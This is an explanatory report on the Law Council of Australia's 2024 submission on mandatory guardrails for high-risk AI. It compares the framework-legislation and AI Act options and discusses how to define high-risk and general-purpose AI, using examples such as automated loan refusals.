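# The Law Council of Australia's 2024 submission on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI

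## The Law Council's earlier position and the government's 2024 proposal

The Law Council of Australia is the national body of the Australian legal profession. On 9 October 2024 it sent the federal government a submission on a plan to place binding duties on organisations that develop or deploy high-risk artificial intelligence (AI). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had published the plan on 5 September in its proposals paper. The department proposed ten duties, which it called "mandatory guardrails", including risk management, testing and record-keeping. They would cover AI whose known or foreseeable uses carry a high risk, as well as general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes.

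The Law Council of Australia favoured mandatory guardrails over a comprehensive AI Act "at this early stage", according to its short account of the submission, *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024). Both parts of that position go back to advice it gave the same department in August 2023, a year before the government proposed the guardrails.

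### Who the Law Council speaks for

The Law Council dates from 1933. Its members, which it calls constituent bodies, are 16 state and territory law societies and bar associations, and Law Firms Australia. Through them it represented more than 104,000 lawyers in 2024, according to its May submission to a Senate committee, the Law Council of Australia's *Inquiry into the opportunities and impacts of the uptake of artificial intelligence* (2024). Each constituent body appoints one director to a board of 23, and six elected executive members fill the other seats. The board meets quarterly to set policy. Between meetings the executive members take over, under a president who normally serves for one year.

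When the government consults on a new law, the Law Council gathers contributions from constituent bodies and its own specialist committees, then lodges a submission in its own name. The contributors change each time. Four law societies helped with the August 2023 submission, along with the Law Council's Futures Committee and five Business Law Section committees, which cover competition and consumer law, digital commerce, intellectual property, media and privacy. For the Senate submission nine months later, the Law Council thanked two law societies, the Victorian Bar and members of one committee.

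### More than a voluntary code, but no AI Act

In June 2023 the department released a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. The Law Council replied on 17 August, and its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* summarises that reply. At the time, Australia governed AI mostly through voluntary principles and general laws. The Law Council thought the risks justified a "strengthened and precautionary approach" wherever evidence showed that existing law fell short. It wanted the government to expand current legislation and, where necessary, pass new laws aimed at particular problems, rather than pass a comprehensive "AI Act".

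The Law Council gave its reasons in the full text, which it attached to its Senate submission as Appendix A. A voluntary code is flexible, but it works only if companies adopt it and comply. The Law Council considered codes unsuitable where conduct could cause significant harm and the people responsible had little incentive to prevent it. It thought the history of social media and privacy supported acting early. It also thought ordinary citizens were badly placed to protect themselves, since they know little about the systems that affect them and often lack the money to challenge an abuse.

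The Law Council made two arguments against an AI Act. First, there was no international consensus on how to regulate AI, and the Law Council doubted that a suitable uniform model would emerge for Australia to copy, because the subject covered so many issues. Second, it argued that an Act would soon need heavy revision because the technology was changing, AI was appearing in ordinary products, and public views about acceptable uses would shift.

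The second argument is weaker, because fast change would make a narrow statute outdated as well as a broad one. The Law Council proposed writing rules as technology-neutral principles and reviewing them more often than the usual five years, and a parliament could do both in an AI Act. The breadth of the subject is a better reason for caution, though it too depends on timing, since the objection in the body of the submission applies "at this time".

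In place of an Act the Law Council proposed a taskforce. It would spend 18 months watching how binding rules worked in places such as the European Union and China, and how softer guidance worked in Singapore and the United States. It would also check which Australian laws already dealt with the risks, and could then recommend reforms. The Law Council did not want known problems to wait that long. It asked for early action on three:

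- facial recognition and other uses of biometric data, with a moratorium in high-risk areas of decision-making until a legal framework was in place
- "social scoring", in which an authority rates citizens by their behaviour
- AI-generated fakes and scams, through a basic duty to disclose that AI had produced a piece of content.

For most other uses, the Law Council was wary of bans and restrictions in advance. It preferred to "detect and respond", which means monitoring systems in use, finding harm quickly and making the responsible organisation pay. It supported this approach only where detection was prompt, money was an appropriate remedy, penalties were substantial, and recovery was likely enough to give organisations a reason to reduce the risk beforehand. These conditions exclude many cases, such as those where a faulty system costs someone their liberty or reputation, because compensation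 does little to repair that harm.

The Law Council also opposed rules that would bind only the largest providers. It argued that a small company's product can harm people just as badly, and that small companies may be less likely to have adopted voluntary safeguards.

### The lessons of Robodebt

Because of Robodebt, much of the 2023 submission concerns automated decision-making by government. Robodebt was an unlawful scheme in which Centrelink, the federal welfare agency, used automation to raise debts against people who had received social security payments. A royal commission reported in July 2023, six weeks before the Law Council filed its submission, that the scheme was prone to miscalculation and had created false debts.

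Robodebt, Australia's best-known case of harm by automation, was not an AI system, as the Law Council pointed out in May 2024. A law confined to AI would not have covered it, so the Law Council asked for comprehensive reform of automated decision-making alongside its proposals on AI.

The Law Council drew several lessons from the scheme. People could not see how the agency had reached its decisions, so the Law Council wanted every automated decision to come with a full audit trail and allow for a statement of reasons that a human could explain. Recipients' access to outside review had also been restricted while the scheme ran, so the Law Council insisted that automation must never cut people off from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, tribunals that can reconsider a decision on its merits, or freedom of information requests. It also called for random audits by humans and for legislation to expressly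 authorise any use of a computer program to exercise an agency's legal powers.

The Robodebt royal commission had recommended that the government consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The Law Council supported such a body and suggested that it might form part of a wider AI supervisor. The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023. By September 2024 the Attorney-General's Department was working on the legal framework as a separate project, so the guardrails were never meant to be the government's only response to Robodebt.

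In May 2024 the Law Council restated its position to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence. The European Parliament had by then adopted the EU's AI Act. The Law Council thought Australia could borrow the European work on levels of risk, but did not consider a single statute "appropriate for the Australian context". It also made its requests on automated decisions more specific, asking for mandatory risk assessments, a right of appeal to meaningful human review, and perhaps some categories of decision reserved for humans.

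### The proposals paper of September 2024

The government had meanwhile moved towards binding rules. In January 2024 it published an interim response to the 2023 consultation, reporting broad agreement that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm. It promised to consider mandatory guardrails and set up a temporary AI Expert Group to advise on them. Accounts of the group's role differ a little. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says it developed the guardrails in consultation with the group. *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI*, from ADM+S, a research centre with three members in the group, credits the experts with leading the work.

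In its 2024 proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources accepted that existing Australian laws apply to AI. These include privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination and copyright law, as well as sector rules on matters such as medical devices. The department nonetheless found the system "not fit for purpose", for reasons that fall into roughly three groups.

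One of the department's objections concerned responsibility. Parliament wrote many existing laws on the assumption that humans act and decide, and those laws mostly bind deployers, the organisations that use AI. They often do not cover developers, who build and train the models, even when only the developer could have fixed the fault. Another objection concerned proof, because someone harmed by an opaque system may be unable to show what went wrong, and a regulator may be unable to find out how a developer trained a model. The department's last objection was that most laws apply after the harm has happened, and that duties and penalties vary between sectors, although a fault in a widely used system can affect many sectors at once.

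Much of this assessment came from submissions to the 2023 consultation. The paper gives examples of gaps, but not the thorough gap analysis the Law Council had asked for. Some of that work was still to come, as the government had set aside $4.2 million in the 2024–25 Budget to clarify and strengthen existing laws, with reviews of health care, consumer law and copyright.

The department's answer was to require precautions before harm occurs, as Australia already does for medicines and medical devices. An organisation developing or deploying high-risk AI would have to:

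1. set up and publish an accountability process, with clear roles and staff training
2. run a risk management process that considers harm to people and communities as well as technical faults
3. protect its systems and govern its data, which it must obtain legally and whose sources it must disclose
4. test models before release and monitor systems once they are in use
5. make sure that a human can understand the system, intervene and, where necessary, reverse a decision
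6. tell people when AI informs a decision about them or when they are dealing with AI, and make its best efforts to keep AI-generated content detectable
7. give people a way to complain or to contest an outcome
8. share information along the supply chain, so that deployers learn a model's limits and developers hear about serious failures
9. keep records that allow outsiders to check its compliance
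10. complete a conformity assessment, which certifies that it has met the guardrails, before the system goes on the market and periodically afterwards.

Several of these duties resemble what the Law Council requested in 2023, notably the disclosure of AI-generated content and the chance to challenge a decision. The guardrails would add to existing legal obligations rather than replace them.

Most of the proposed mandatory guardrails also appeared in voluntary guidance for businesses. On the day the consultation opened, the government released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which also has ten guardrails. The Law Society of New South Wales' *Mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), a letter to the Law Council, describes nine of the ten mandatory guardrails as identical to the voluntary ones, while the standard itself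 describes the two sets as "aligned closely". Only the tenth differs in substance, because the mandatory version requires a conformity assessment where the voluntary one asks organisations to engage with their stakeholders.

The overlap was deliberate, because the department wanted businesses to adopt the standard early and so prepare for later regulation. As a result, the consultation was more about whether to make good practice compulsory, for whom, and with what proof of compliance, than about what good practice is. In October 2025 the department published its Guidance for AI Adoption, which updates the voluntary standard and simplifies it into six practices.

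The proposals paper offered three ways to make the guardrails law:

- Option 1, the domain-specific approach, would write them into existing laws, one field at a time.
- Option 2, framework legislation, would set common definitions and guardrails in a new law and apply them through amendments to existing laws.
- Option 3, the whole-of-economy approach, would create a single new AI Act for all sectors.

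For a year, the Law Council had argued against an approach very similar to Option 3. It had called for expanding existing laws and adding targeted ones, which left open whether it would prefer Option 1 or Option 2.

### The consultation and the Law Council's contributors

*Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024 and that 275 submissions had been published by 17 October. The total eventually passed 300, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*. The Law Council of Australia's summary of its submission, *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), dates the submission 9 October, five days after the consultation closed.

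The Law Council drew on contributions from three constituent bodies, the Queensland Law Society, the Law Institute of Victoria and the Law Society of New South Wales, as well as from its own Futures Committee and Business Law Section. The president of the Law Society of New South Wales sent its letter to the Law Council's chief executive on 27 September, a week before the deadline. The letter, which had input from the society's Privacy and Data Law Committee, addresses the guardrails one by one. The society wanted testing to be done by people accredited in the subject. It also wanted accredited third parties, government entities or regulators to carry out conformity assessments, rather than the organisations being assessed. The Law Council was free to adopt, soften or leave out these requests.

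## Support for binding rules and the choice of framework legislation

This account of the October 2024 submission is based on the two summaries that the Law Council of Australia published and on its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024). The *Review*, a November submission to the Treasury, quotes the October submission and cites it by page.

### The case for binding rules

The Law Council thought the department had prepared its proposals paper thoughtfully, and it accepted the paper's premise that AI could improve social and economic well-being but also carried risks, some of them unforeseeable, for which existing Australian law might offer no adequate remedy. It therefore agreed with the department's focus on risk and emphasis on prevention.

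In August 2023 the Law Council of Australia called for a precautionary approach wherever existing law fell short, but it also warned that rules imposed in advance are hard to write for a fast-moving industry, because it is difficult to separate harmful conduct from neutral or useful conduct. In October 2024 it gave mandatory guardrails a fairly cautious endorsement, saying they "could be effective" in making harm less likely. The two positions are close, since the Law Council had always wanted early action on high-risk uses, and the guardrails would not apply to most ordinary uses of AI.

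The Law Council of Australia wanted the guardrails to apply across the AI supply chain and throughout the AI lifecycle, from a system's design to its retirement. Different organisations would then have different duties at different times. In an example from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the developer of a facial recognition system would have to test its accuracy for different social groups, and the deployer would monitor it in use.

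The Law Council had made a similar argument in 2023 under the name "product stewardship". It wanted everyone from the original developer to the final supplier to be accountable for the use of AI. Each would have to disclose enough for other organisations to understand the product and for a regulator to check that risk management was working.

The Law Council also considered it critical that the framework be flexible and scalable as technology changed, to leave enough room for innovation. It had explained in 2023 that a flexible framework would build on organisations' existing processes, such as privacy assessments and company-wide risk management, while a scalable one could handle data and cloud services that cross borders, where several countries' rules may apply to one product.

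Finally, the Law Council saw merit in limiting AI-specific laws to high-risk and general-purpose AI until a "further, more meaningful review" could draw on a growing body of evidence and on examples of AI use from around the world. The Law Council did not suggest a date for the review in either summary.

### How the three options would work

Under Option 1, the domain-specific approach, each government department would review its own laws and add any missing guardrails. The regulators that already administer those laws would enforce the new duties with their existing powers. Rishi Sunak's government took a similar approach in the United Kingdom, giving regulators five common principles to interpret.

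The Department of Industry, Science and Resources saw some advantages in regulating AI through existing laws. Businesses know these laws, the government could learn as it went, and a company working in a single sector would face little duplication. However, departments might define AI differently, and a regulator without the money or expertise might not make AI a priority. Duties that apply before a product goes on sale would be possible only where existing law already allows them, as it does for medicines.

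Option 2, framework legislation, would set out the definitions, the threshold for high risk and the guardrails in a new Act. These provisions would become enforceable only when other laws referred to them. The regulator responsible for each of those laws would then enforce the guardrails, using the penalties in that law. The department modelled this option on the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which contains standard monitoring, investigation and enforcement powers for use under other Acts. The department expected other departments to adopt the guardrails unless they had compelling policy reasons not to.

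In its November submission, the Law Council of Australia considered who should be responsible for harm from AI-generated content. It suggested that, if this proved uncertain, Parliament could amend the definitions of "supplier" and "manufacturer" in the Australian Consumer Law to include "deployer" and "developer", as the guardrails would use those terms. Option 2 would need many such amendments across many laws.

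The department's assessment of Option 2 is partly inconsistent. It listed covering gaps between regimes, which companies might otherwise exploit, as a benefit, but it also listed remaining gaps as a limitation. The limitation is more convincing, because common definitions would help where several existing laws apply to AI in different ways but would add nothing where no law applies. Penalties would still vary between sectors, and progress would depend on several departments agreeing to amend their laws at about the same time.

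Option 3, the whole-of-economy approach, would put the definitions, guardrails and means of enforcement in one Act that bound developers and deployers directly. An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce the Act where existing regulators had no role. Sector laws would remain, and the department would consider letting them take precedence where they met or exceeded the new standard. The department pointed to Canada's draft AI law, which excluded medical devices because other legislation already regulated them.

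An AI Act would reach developers and make enforcement consistent. However, setting up the regulator would take time and money, and badly drafted exemptions could leave businesses with two sets of duties.

### The preference for Option 2

The Law Council preferred Option 2, framework legislation. It marked this preference in a list of the three options in paragraph 8 of its November submission, citing page 16 of its October submission, but did not mention it in either of its summaries. On that page of the October submission, it wrote that it did not consider a comprehensive AI-specific Act "required at this early stage".

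These positions are compatible, even though Option 2 also needs a new Act about AI. A framework Act imposes no duties until other laws adopt it, so the government could extend the guardrails one field at a time. This suits the "gradual introduction of regulations" that the Law Council recommended in October and again in November, when it added that the regulations should come "across various sectors".

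Option 1 would also be gradual, but the Law Council's earlier submissions suggest why it might have wanted something more. In 2023 it called for a harmonised approach that would avoid duplication and fragmentation. In May 2024 it told the Senate committee that any Australian framework must be coordinated, even without a single body in charge of AI. Option 2 provides common definitions from the start, whereas Option 1 would rely on separate departments to keep their amendments consistent.

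The Law Council had softened its language since 2023. In the executive summary of its 2023 submission, it wrote that the government "should not seek to explicitly regulate AI" through a comprehensive AI Act. In October 2024 it wrote that, "on balance", such an Act was not yet required. This wording leaves more room for an AI Act later, and "on balance" implies that there were reasonable arguments for one. The change is smaller than these quotations suggest, because the body of the 2023 submission had already limited the objection to "at this time".

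There is also a difference between two lists of what the Law Council called its "multi-faceted" approach to regulating AI. Four elements appear in both the May 2024 submission to the Senate and the November 2024 submission to the Treasury:

- an initial focus on high-risk AI technology and applications
- a stronger, precautionary approach where evidence shows that existing law is insufficient
- comprehensive reform of automated decision-making, including by government
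- study of other countries' models to find an approach that suits Australia.

The fifth element of the May list was to expand current legislation and pass targeted new laws where necessary, rather than regulate through a comprehensive AI Act. The November list omits this element, and the Law Council did not explain why. It still objected to an AI Act and quoted that objection two pages later.

### A developer that no sector law covers

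The Law Society of New South Wales identified the main weakness of Option 2 before the Law Council lodged its submission. The society weighed all three options in its letter of 27 September but did not choose one.

The society thought Option 1 might reduce inconsistency and duplication, a more favourable view than the department's, but expected that reviewing and amending so many laws would be slow. It described Option 2 as a middle ground that could adapt existing laws and expand regulators' powers. But because Option 2 relied on those laws, the society thought it "unlikely to capture AI developers" or other areas they do not cover. It thought Option 3 might bring Australia's approach closer to that of other countries, given the EU's AI Act and the United Kingdom's plans for legislation. The society expected an Australian Act to overlap with existing laws and need frequent amendment, but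 noted that the guardrails would apply only to a limited set of uses.

To see how the problem with developers could arise, suppose an Australian company trains a general-purpose language model and sells access to a software firm, which uses it to build a tool for ranking job applicants. An employer buys the tool, which ranks older applicants too low. Suppose also that Parliament has already passed a framework Act and amended anti-discrimination law to refer to that Act. The employer must therefore monitor the tool, tell applicants about it and let them challenge the result.

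The fault, however, lies in the model's training, which the employer can neither inspect nor change. The framework Act includes duties for the company that trained the model, such as testing it and disclosing its data sources. A regulator can enforce those duties only through another law that covers the company and has been amended to refer to the framework. The company did not use the tool to hire anyone, has no financial services licence and makes no medical devices. If none of the amended laws covers it, nobody can enforce its duties.

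The Law Council of Australia thought the broad definition of "manufacturer" in consumer law could cover developers of AI applications, for example where a product with a safety defect injures someone. But losing a job opportunity is hard to treat as an injury from an unsafe product. The employer could instead use its contract to demand information about the model. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (2024) doubted this kind of solution, warning in its submission that many developers are overseas and that smaller Australian businesses may lack the bargaining power to get what they need.

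Parliament could also widen an existing law to cover all developers of general-purpose models, then attach the guardrails to it. This would solve the problem, but it would place a direct duty on developers across the economy, which is much of what Option 3 would do.

The gap is especially awkward for the Law Council because it wanted duties across the whole supply chain and accepted AI-specific law for general-purpose AI. The developer of a general-purpose model has to manage many of the risks before anyone has chosen a use for it, when it is not yet clear which sector's law would apply. The Law Council did not address this problem in either summary.

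### What the New South Wales society asked of the guardrails

The society supported giving the guardrails legal force. It compared them to the Australian Privacy Principles, which are binding under the Privacy Act 1988 but stay flexible because guidance helps to interpret them. The comparison does little to support Option 2, because the Privacy Act binds organisations directly.

Most of the society's other requests, which the Law Council did not mention in its summaries, would make the guardrails more specific. The society wanted the outside conformity assessments it had proposed to use standard measures so that results would be comparable. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had left open whether developers, third parties, government entities or regulators should carry out conformity assessments, and acknowledged that qualified assessors might be scarce at first. In its submission,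 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC, 2024), the corporate and financial regulator, questioned whether it would be efficient for regulators to do this when organisations were using a large and growing number of models.

On testing, the Law Society of New South Wales wanted organisations to report results to someone with authority inside the organisation. It also asked for:

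- examples of suitable risk management processes, especially for organisations that are the final users of a system
- benchmarks for the quality, origin and security of data
- prompt handling of complaints, with clear communication
- record-keeping that matches external standards, such as those in federal and state archives legislation
- an explanation of how the duty to tell people about AI would fit with a privacy bill then before Parliament, which would require privacy policies to disclose certain automated decisions.

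The guardrails could easily overlap with other reforms. For example, two laws might require an organisation to tell someone about the same automated decision, but set different tests for when the duty applies.

### The argument for an AI Act

Consumer groups and several academics preferred Option 3. CHOICE, Australia's largest consumer group, argued that a single Act could provide every benefit of framework legislation without the gaps in coverage and enforcement. CHOICE (2024) also rejected the department's comparison with the Regulatory Powers Act. That Act brought consistency to existing laws, whereas CHOICE thought AI needed new laws and new enforcement methods. It considered the Therapeutic Goods Act, the Civil Aviation Act and the Gene Technology Act better precedents because each regulates a technology or industry directly.

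This is a strong objection to Option 2, because standard powers help a regulator only if the law it enforces covers the company at fault. CHOICE wanted an AI Commissioner with civil and criminal penalty powers, who could also help keep the guardrails up to date.

CHOICE supported its case with an early 2024 survey of 1,058 households, in which 78 per cent wanted businesses to ensure that AI systems were fair and safe before release, and 69 per cent wanted the government to have an independent third party assess the risks. These results are good evidence of support for preventive rules and outside checks, but they offer little basis for choosing between Options 2 and 3, because an Act of either kind could contain such rules.

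To address the worry that an AI Act would soon be out of date, the academics Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) proposed putting the basic duties in an Act and the detail in disallowable instruments, which are binding rules that Parliament can overturn. The government could then update the definition of high risk, the content of the guardrails and the list of general-purpose models they cover without needing a new Act each time. Some heavily regulated sectors could be exempt, and a central AI body, perhaps a temporary one, would keep the system current.

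This largely answers the Law Council's 2023 argument that an AI Act would need heavy revision. Its argument about breadth is also weaker against Option 3 than against a truly comprehensive Act, since the guardrails would cover only high-risk and general-purpose AI. The Law Council's stronger remaining objection is about timing, because Parliament would find it harder to change course after creating a regulator and a full set of duties than after making a few sector amendments.

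Other supporters of an AI Act had narrower reasons. The think tank Per Capita wanted an AI Commissioner who could regulate across the whole economy, according to its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The National Environmental Law Association (NELA) thought an Act was the best way to give environmental effects enough weight.

### Why others chose framework legislation

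The Australian Institute of Company Directors, which had more than 53,000 members, came closest to the Law Council's position. It called Option 2 the most practical and balanced choice and rejected Option 3 "at this early stage", the same words the Law Council used. It thought Option 1 would take too long and make inconsistencies worse. It also wanted Australia to learn from the countries where most AI development happens before passing an economy-wide law. It pointed to concerns that the EU's Act was unclear and might stifle innovation.

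ASIC thought Options 1 and 2 would both keep regulators' responsibilities clear, but expected Option 2 to give a more consistent baseline. It conceded that Option 3 would probably close the gaps in coverage, but was concerned that another regulator would create unclear boundaries and make less use of existing regulators' knowledge. ASIC has an interest in how the government divides this work, but it also has long experience administering laws that overlap with those of other agencies.

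ASIC thought an extra regulator would make it harder for consumers to know where to seek redress, while CHOICE thought separate sector laws already made this hard. CHOICE proposed a digital ombudsman to take complaints and refer them to the right body. An ombudsman could help under either option, so confusion about where to complain is not a decisive reason to choose one over the other.

The Financial Services Council (FSC) represents more than 100 companies in funds management, superannuation and financial advice. In its *Consultation on Proposals Paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI* (2024), the FSC supported Option 2, provided the legislation was light-touch and left ample room for self-regulation. It also believed Option 2 would avoid the need to update each regulatory regime individually. This does not match the department's description, in which the framework has no effect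 until other laws refer to it. The FSC asked for clear review triggers based on both elapsed time and advances in technology, which is more definite than the later review the Law Council had in mind.

Some supporters saw framework legislation as a first step. Reddy, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Response to proposals paper on introducing mandatory guardrails for AI*, recommended it "in the near term", along with amendments to existing laws.

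The Human Technology Institute (2024) at the University of Technology Sydney thought either Option 2 or Option 3 could work if drafted carefully. One of its directors, Edward Santow, sat on the government's AI Expert Group. Its submission focused on what the legislation should contain. The institute wanted developers and deployers to take reasonable steps to comply, and proposed a presumption that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is legally liable for its effects, unless they can show otherwise. It also suggested a "piggy-back" provision, modelled on Victoria's human rights charter, to support people who already had grounds to sue. This provision would help the rejected job applicant only if they already had a claim against someone, so under Option 2 there would still be no regulator to enforce the developer's own duties.

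## How to define AI and decide what is high-risk

All three legislative options required a definition of high-risk AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources defined one category by how a system is used and treated general-purpose models as a separate category. The Law Council of Australia supported a risk-based approach, but neither of its summaries includes a view on the detailed criteria, on whether to define high risk by principles or by a list, or on banning some uses.

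### Six principles for known or foreseeable uses

Under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' first category, an organisation would assess its own use of AI by considering the risk of:

- (a) unjustified harm to an individual's human rights, as recognised in Australian law and Australia's international obligations
- (b) harm to an individual's physical or mental health or safety
- (c) adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on an individual
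- (d) harm to groups of people or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- (e) harm to the wider Australian economy, society, environment and rule of law.

Principle (f) is the severity and extent of the harms in (a) to (e).

The principles resemble tests in the EU and in Canada's draft law. But Australia has no single federal charter of rights, and its federal human rights laws deal mostly with discrimination based on age, disability, race or sex. Principle (a) therefore also refers to international obligations.

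The department gave some borderline examples. A tool that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it affects access to work and could discriminate. A tool that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. Facial recognition could be high-risk or not, depending on whether it helps decide who receives a government service or unlocks someone's own phone.

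The department proposed to treat defence and national security separately. The Human Technology Institute opposed a blanket exemption and wanted agencies to apply to an independent body for each exemption, much as they apply for warrants.

### General-purpose AI as a category of its own

The department adapted its definition of general-purpose AI from Canada's draft law. Nobody can foresee every use of such a model, and the department feared that by the time a danger became foreseeable, it might be too late to prevent it. It therefore proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, but asked whether fewer or different duties should apply to some of them.

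The department described the category as covering only "advanced, highly-capable" models, but its proposed definition sets no minimum level of capability, so a small language model that can summarise, translate and answer questions would qualify.

The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) objected to treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. The association said some uses might carry little risk, such as customer service chatbots and small language models in non-critical applications. It thought a definition based on use would still catch the dangerous cases.

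The University of Sydney's *Response to proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* made the same objection as industry, even though the university supported a dedicated AI Act. The university had a chatbot that answered questions about its policies and procedures. It thought the chatbot could be high-risk if released unmodified to students, but not if only selected staff who understood its limits could use it. The university asked whether the department meant to cover systems like this or only their underlying models.

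The objection is much weaker if the department meant only the models. In the department's terms, GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system built around it. The model's developer would have the extra duties, and a shop with a harmless chatbot would have none unless its own use was high-risk. But the department's definition of a developer includes anyone who adapts a model, and the university said that local modification of overseas models was already fairly common. Some organisations with low-risk products could therefore have a developer's duties.

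The EU's AI Act imposes some duties on all general-purpose models and more on those that pose a "systemic risk". The department asked whether Australia should identify high-risk models by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Australian Information Industry Association thought that computing power was not the same as risk and that the EU's threshold of 10^25 might soon be obsolete. The University of Sydney preferred to judge models by their reach, their potential for unexpected behaviour and the settings in which people use them. A computing threshold is crude, but a developer can apply it before anyone has chosen a use for the model, which is when the department wanted precautions to start.

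The Human Technology Institute had not reached a view on general-purpose AI. The Law Council of Australia referred to "high-risk and general-purpose AI use cases", a phrase about uses rather than models. It accepted that AI-specific law could cover general-purpose AI, but it may not have wanted every such model to count as high-risk.

### What counts as AI

Both categories also depend on a definition of AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources defined an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

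On 20 November 2024, six weeks after its guardrails submission, the Law Council of Australia criticised the Treasury's definition of AI, which had the same core wording. The definition appeared in a discussion paper for the Treasury's review of how consumer law applies to AI, and it added a list of techniques that AI systems may use, including machine learning, expert systems and speech recognition. The Law Council called the definition "potentially broad" and noted that it covered systems that had existed for some time, such as machine learning. The Treasury had also defined generative AI and large language models, but the Law Council could not tell which technologies were of particular concern.

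The Law Council thought the government first had to decide precisely what to regulate, and whether to do so through standalone legislation or existing laws. It argued that nobody could meaningfully answer the Treasury's 11 questions until both decisions had been made across the whole of government.

This complaint was about the Treasury's paper, and it does not appear in either summary of the October submission. A similar criticism could apply to the guardrails, but a broad definition would cause fewer problems there because the high-risk test would exclude most ordinary software. Organisations would still have to check many established systems against the six principles.

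The age of a technique is also not a good reason to exclude it. The department's examples of harm include a recruitment tool that favoured men, which Amazon had abandoned by October 2018. A definition limited to newer generative systems could miss such tools.

The Human Technology Institute recommended adopting a definition already in force elsewhere, such as the EU's, to help companies that operate in several countries. The Australian Information Industry Association thought the EU's wording was ambiguous enough to cover the auto-sum function in Excel. That seems exaggerated, since auto-sum applies a fixed formula. It is harder to decide whether the EU's wording covers a scorecard that a bank derives from past repayments using simple statistics.

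The Law Institute of Victoria, a constituent body of the Law Council, took a different approach to older techniques in its December 2024 submission, *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Court and Tribunals*. It recommended narrowing the same basic definition for use in courts, but wanted the narrower version to specifically mention machine learning, along with generative AI and deepfakes.

### Principles or a list

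The EU and Canada had identified high-risk uses by listing them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources grouped these uses into nine areas, including biometrics, employment, education, law enforcement, and access to essential services such as credit. It asked whether Australia should do the same or rely on principles. A list could be part of a new Act, or the examples could appear in guidance. The department worried mainly that a fixed list would catch harmless uses within a generally risky field.

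The Human Technology Institute illustrated the problem with two imaginary tools. One manages stationery in a hospital and would count as high-risk if the list covered all of health care. The other matches supermarket customers' faces to their social media profiles and records their shopping habits without permission. A list might leave it out because supermarkets seem low-risk. The institute also worried that companies would misdescribe where they planned to use their systems.

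The University of Sydney preferred principles too, because a rigid list could quickly become outdated. It also thought the overseas lists set a lower threshold for high risk than the principles did. "Evaluating learning outcomes", for example, was likely to become a normal use of AI in education and would not always be high-risk. The think tank Per Capita wanted the government to list high-risk settings instead.

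In its September letter to the Law Council, the Law Society of New South Wales proposed principles with practical examples under each one. It supported principles because they are flexible, but thought developers and deployers needed the examples to design their products and comply with the law. Industries differ in how much risk they accept and in what they consider an adverse impact, so two organisations could apply the same principle differently.

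The society used as its model the guidance to the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, a federal law that protects essential assets and services. The list of examples would not be exhaustive, so an organisation could not avoid the guardrails just because its use was not listed. The society thought the government could be fairly prescriptive, since the guardrails would apply only in high-risk settings.

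### A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications

In November the Law Council of Australia cited media reports that banks were starting to use AI to assess loan applications, which it thought raised questions about transparency, fairness and reliability. A bank might, for example, train a model on its past loans, use it to score home loan applications, and automatically refuse anyone below a certain score.

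Principle (c) is the clearest reason to call this high-risk. An applicant generally has no legal right to a loan, so a refusal may have no legal effect, but it could be "similarly significant". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources mentions access to finance under this principle, and the Human Technology Institute points to European guidance that gives automatic refusal of credit as an example. The University of Sydney found the phrase "similarly significant" unclear. It is harder to apply to a request for a slightly higher credit card limit than to a home loan.

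Principles (a) and (d) raise the possibility of discrimination. Even if the model doesn't use an applicant's race, a postcode can act as a substitute for it. Recent migrants may also receive low scores because they have short credit histories in Australia. The bank could argue that any difference in refusal rates is justified because it reflects people's ability to repay. The department accepts that some interference with rights is justified, but gives no guidance on lending. The bank would also need to test the model to find out whether it treats groups differently. Testing is one of the guardrails, so the bank might have to carry out part of the guardrails to find out whether they apply.

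Principle (b) adds little, since a refusal may be distressing but rarely endangers anyone. The Human Technology Institute wanted this principle to include financial loss, which would cover customers the model approves for loans they cannot repay.

The risk under principle (e) depends largely on whether other banks use the same model. One lender's mistakes are unlikely to harm the economy, but if several large banks bought the same model, they might all wrongly refuse loans to the same people. A bank may not know which models its competitors use.

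Principle (f) leaves the most doubt, because it sets no threshold. The University of Sydney wanted a way to rate harms, for example by whether they are reversible and how many people they affect. It also wanted the principle to include the likelihood of harm. The department mentions likelihood and the effectiveness of any safeguards in its explanation, but not in the principle itself.

Counting safeguards creates another problem, and the university asked whether organisations should assess risk before or after adopting safeguards. If a loan officer reviewed every refusal, the bank might argue that its system was no longer high-risk. The guardrails would then not require the bank to keep the loan officer's review. Assessing risk without counting safeguards would avoid this problem but would cover more systems.

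Together, the principles probably make automatic refusal of home loans high-risk. They are less helpful with similar tools, such as one that recommends a decision to a loan officer or one that checks whether an applicant has attached payslips. A list that named credit decisions would settle the question for automatic refusals, but a broadly worded entry could also cover the payslip checker. The EU's AI Act deals with this by exempting narrow procedural tasks and some preparatory work.

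Under the Law Society of New South Wales' proposal, the guidance could give automatic refusal of a home loan as a high-risk example under principle (c). A bank could then compare its other tools with that example. The comparison would be easier if the guidance also gave low-risk examples, which the society did not request.

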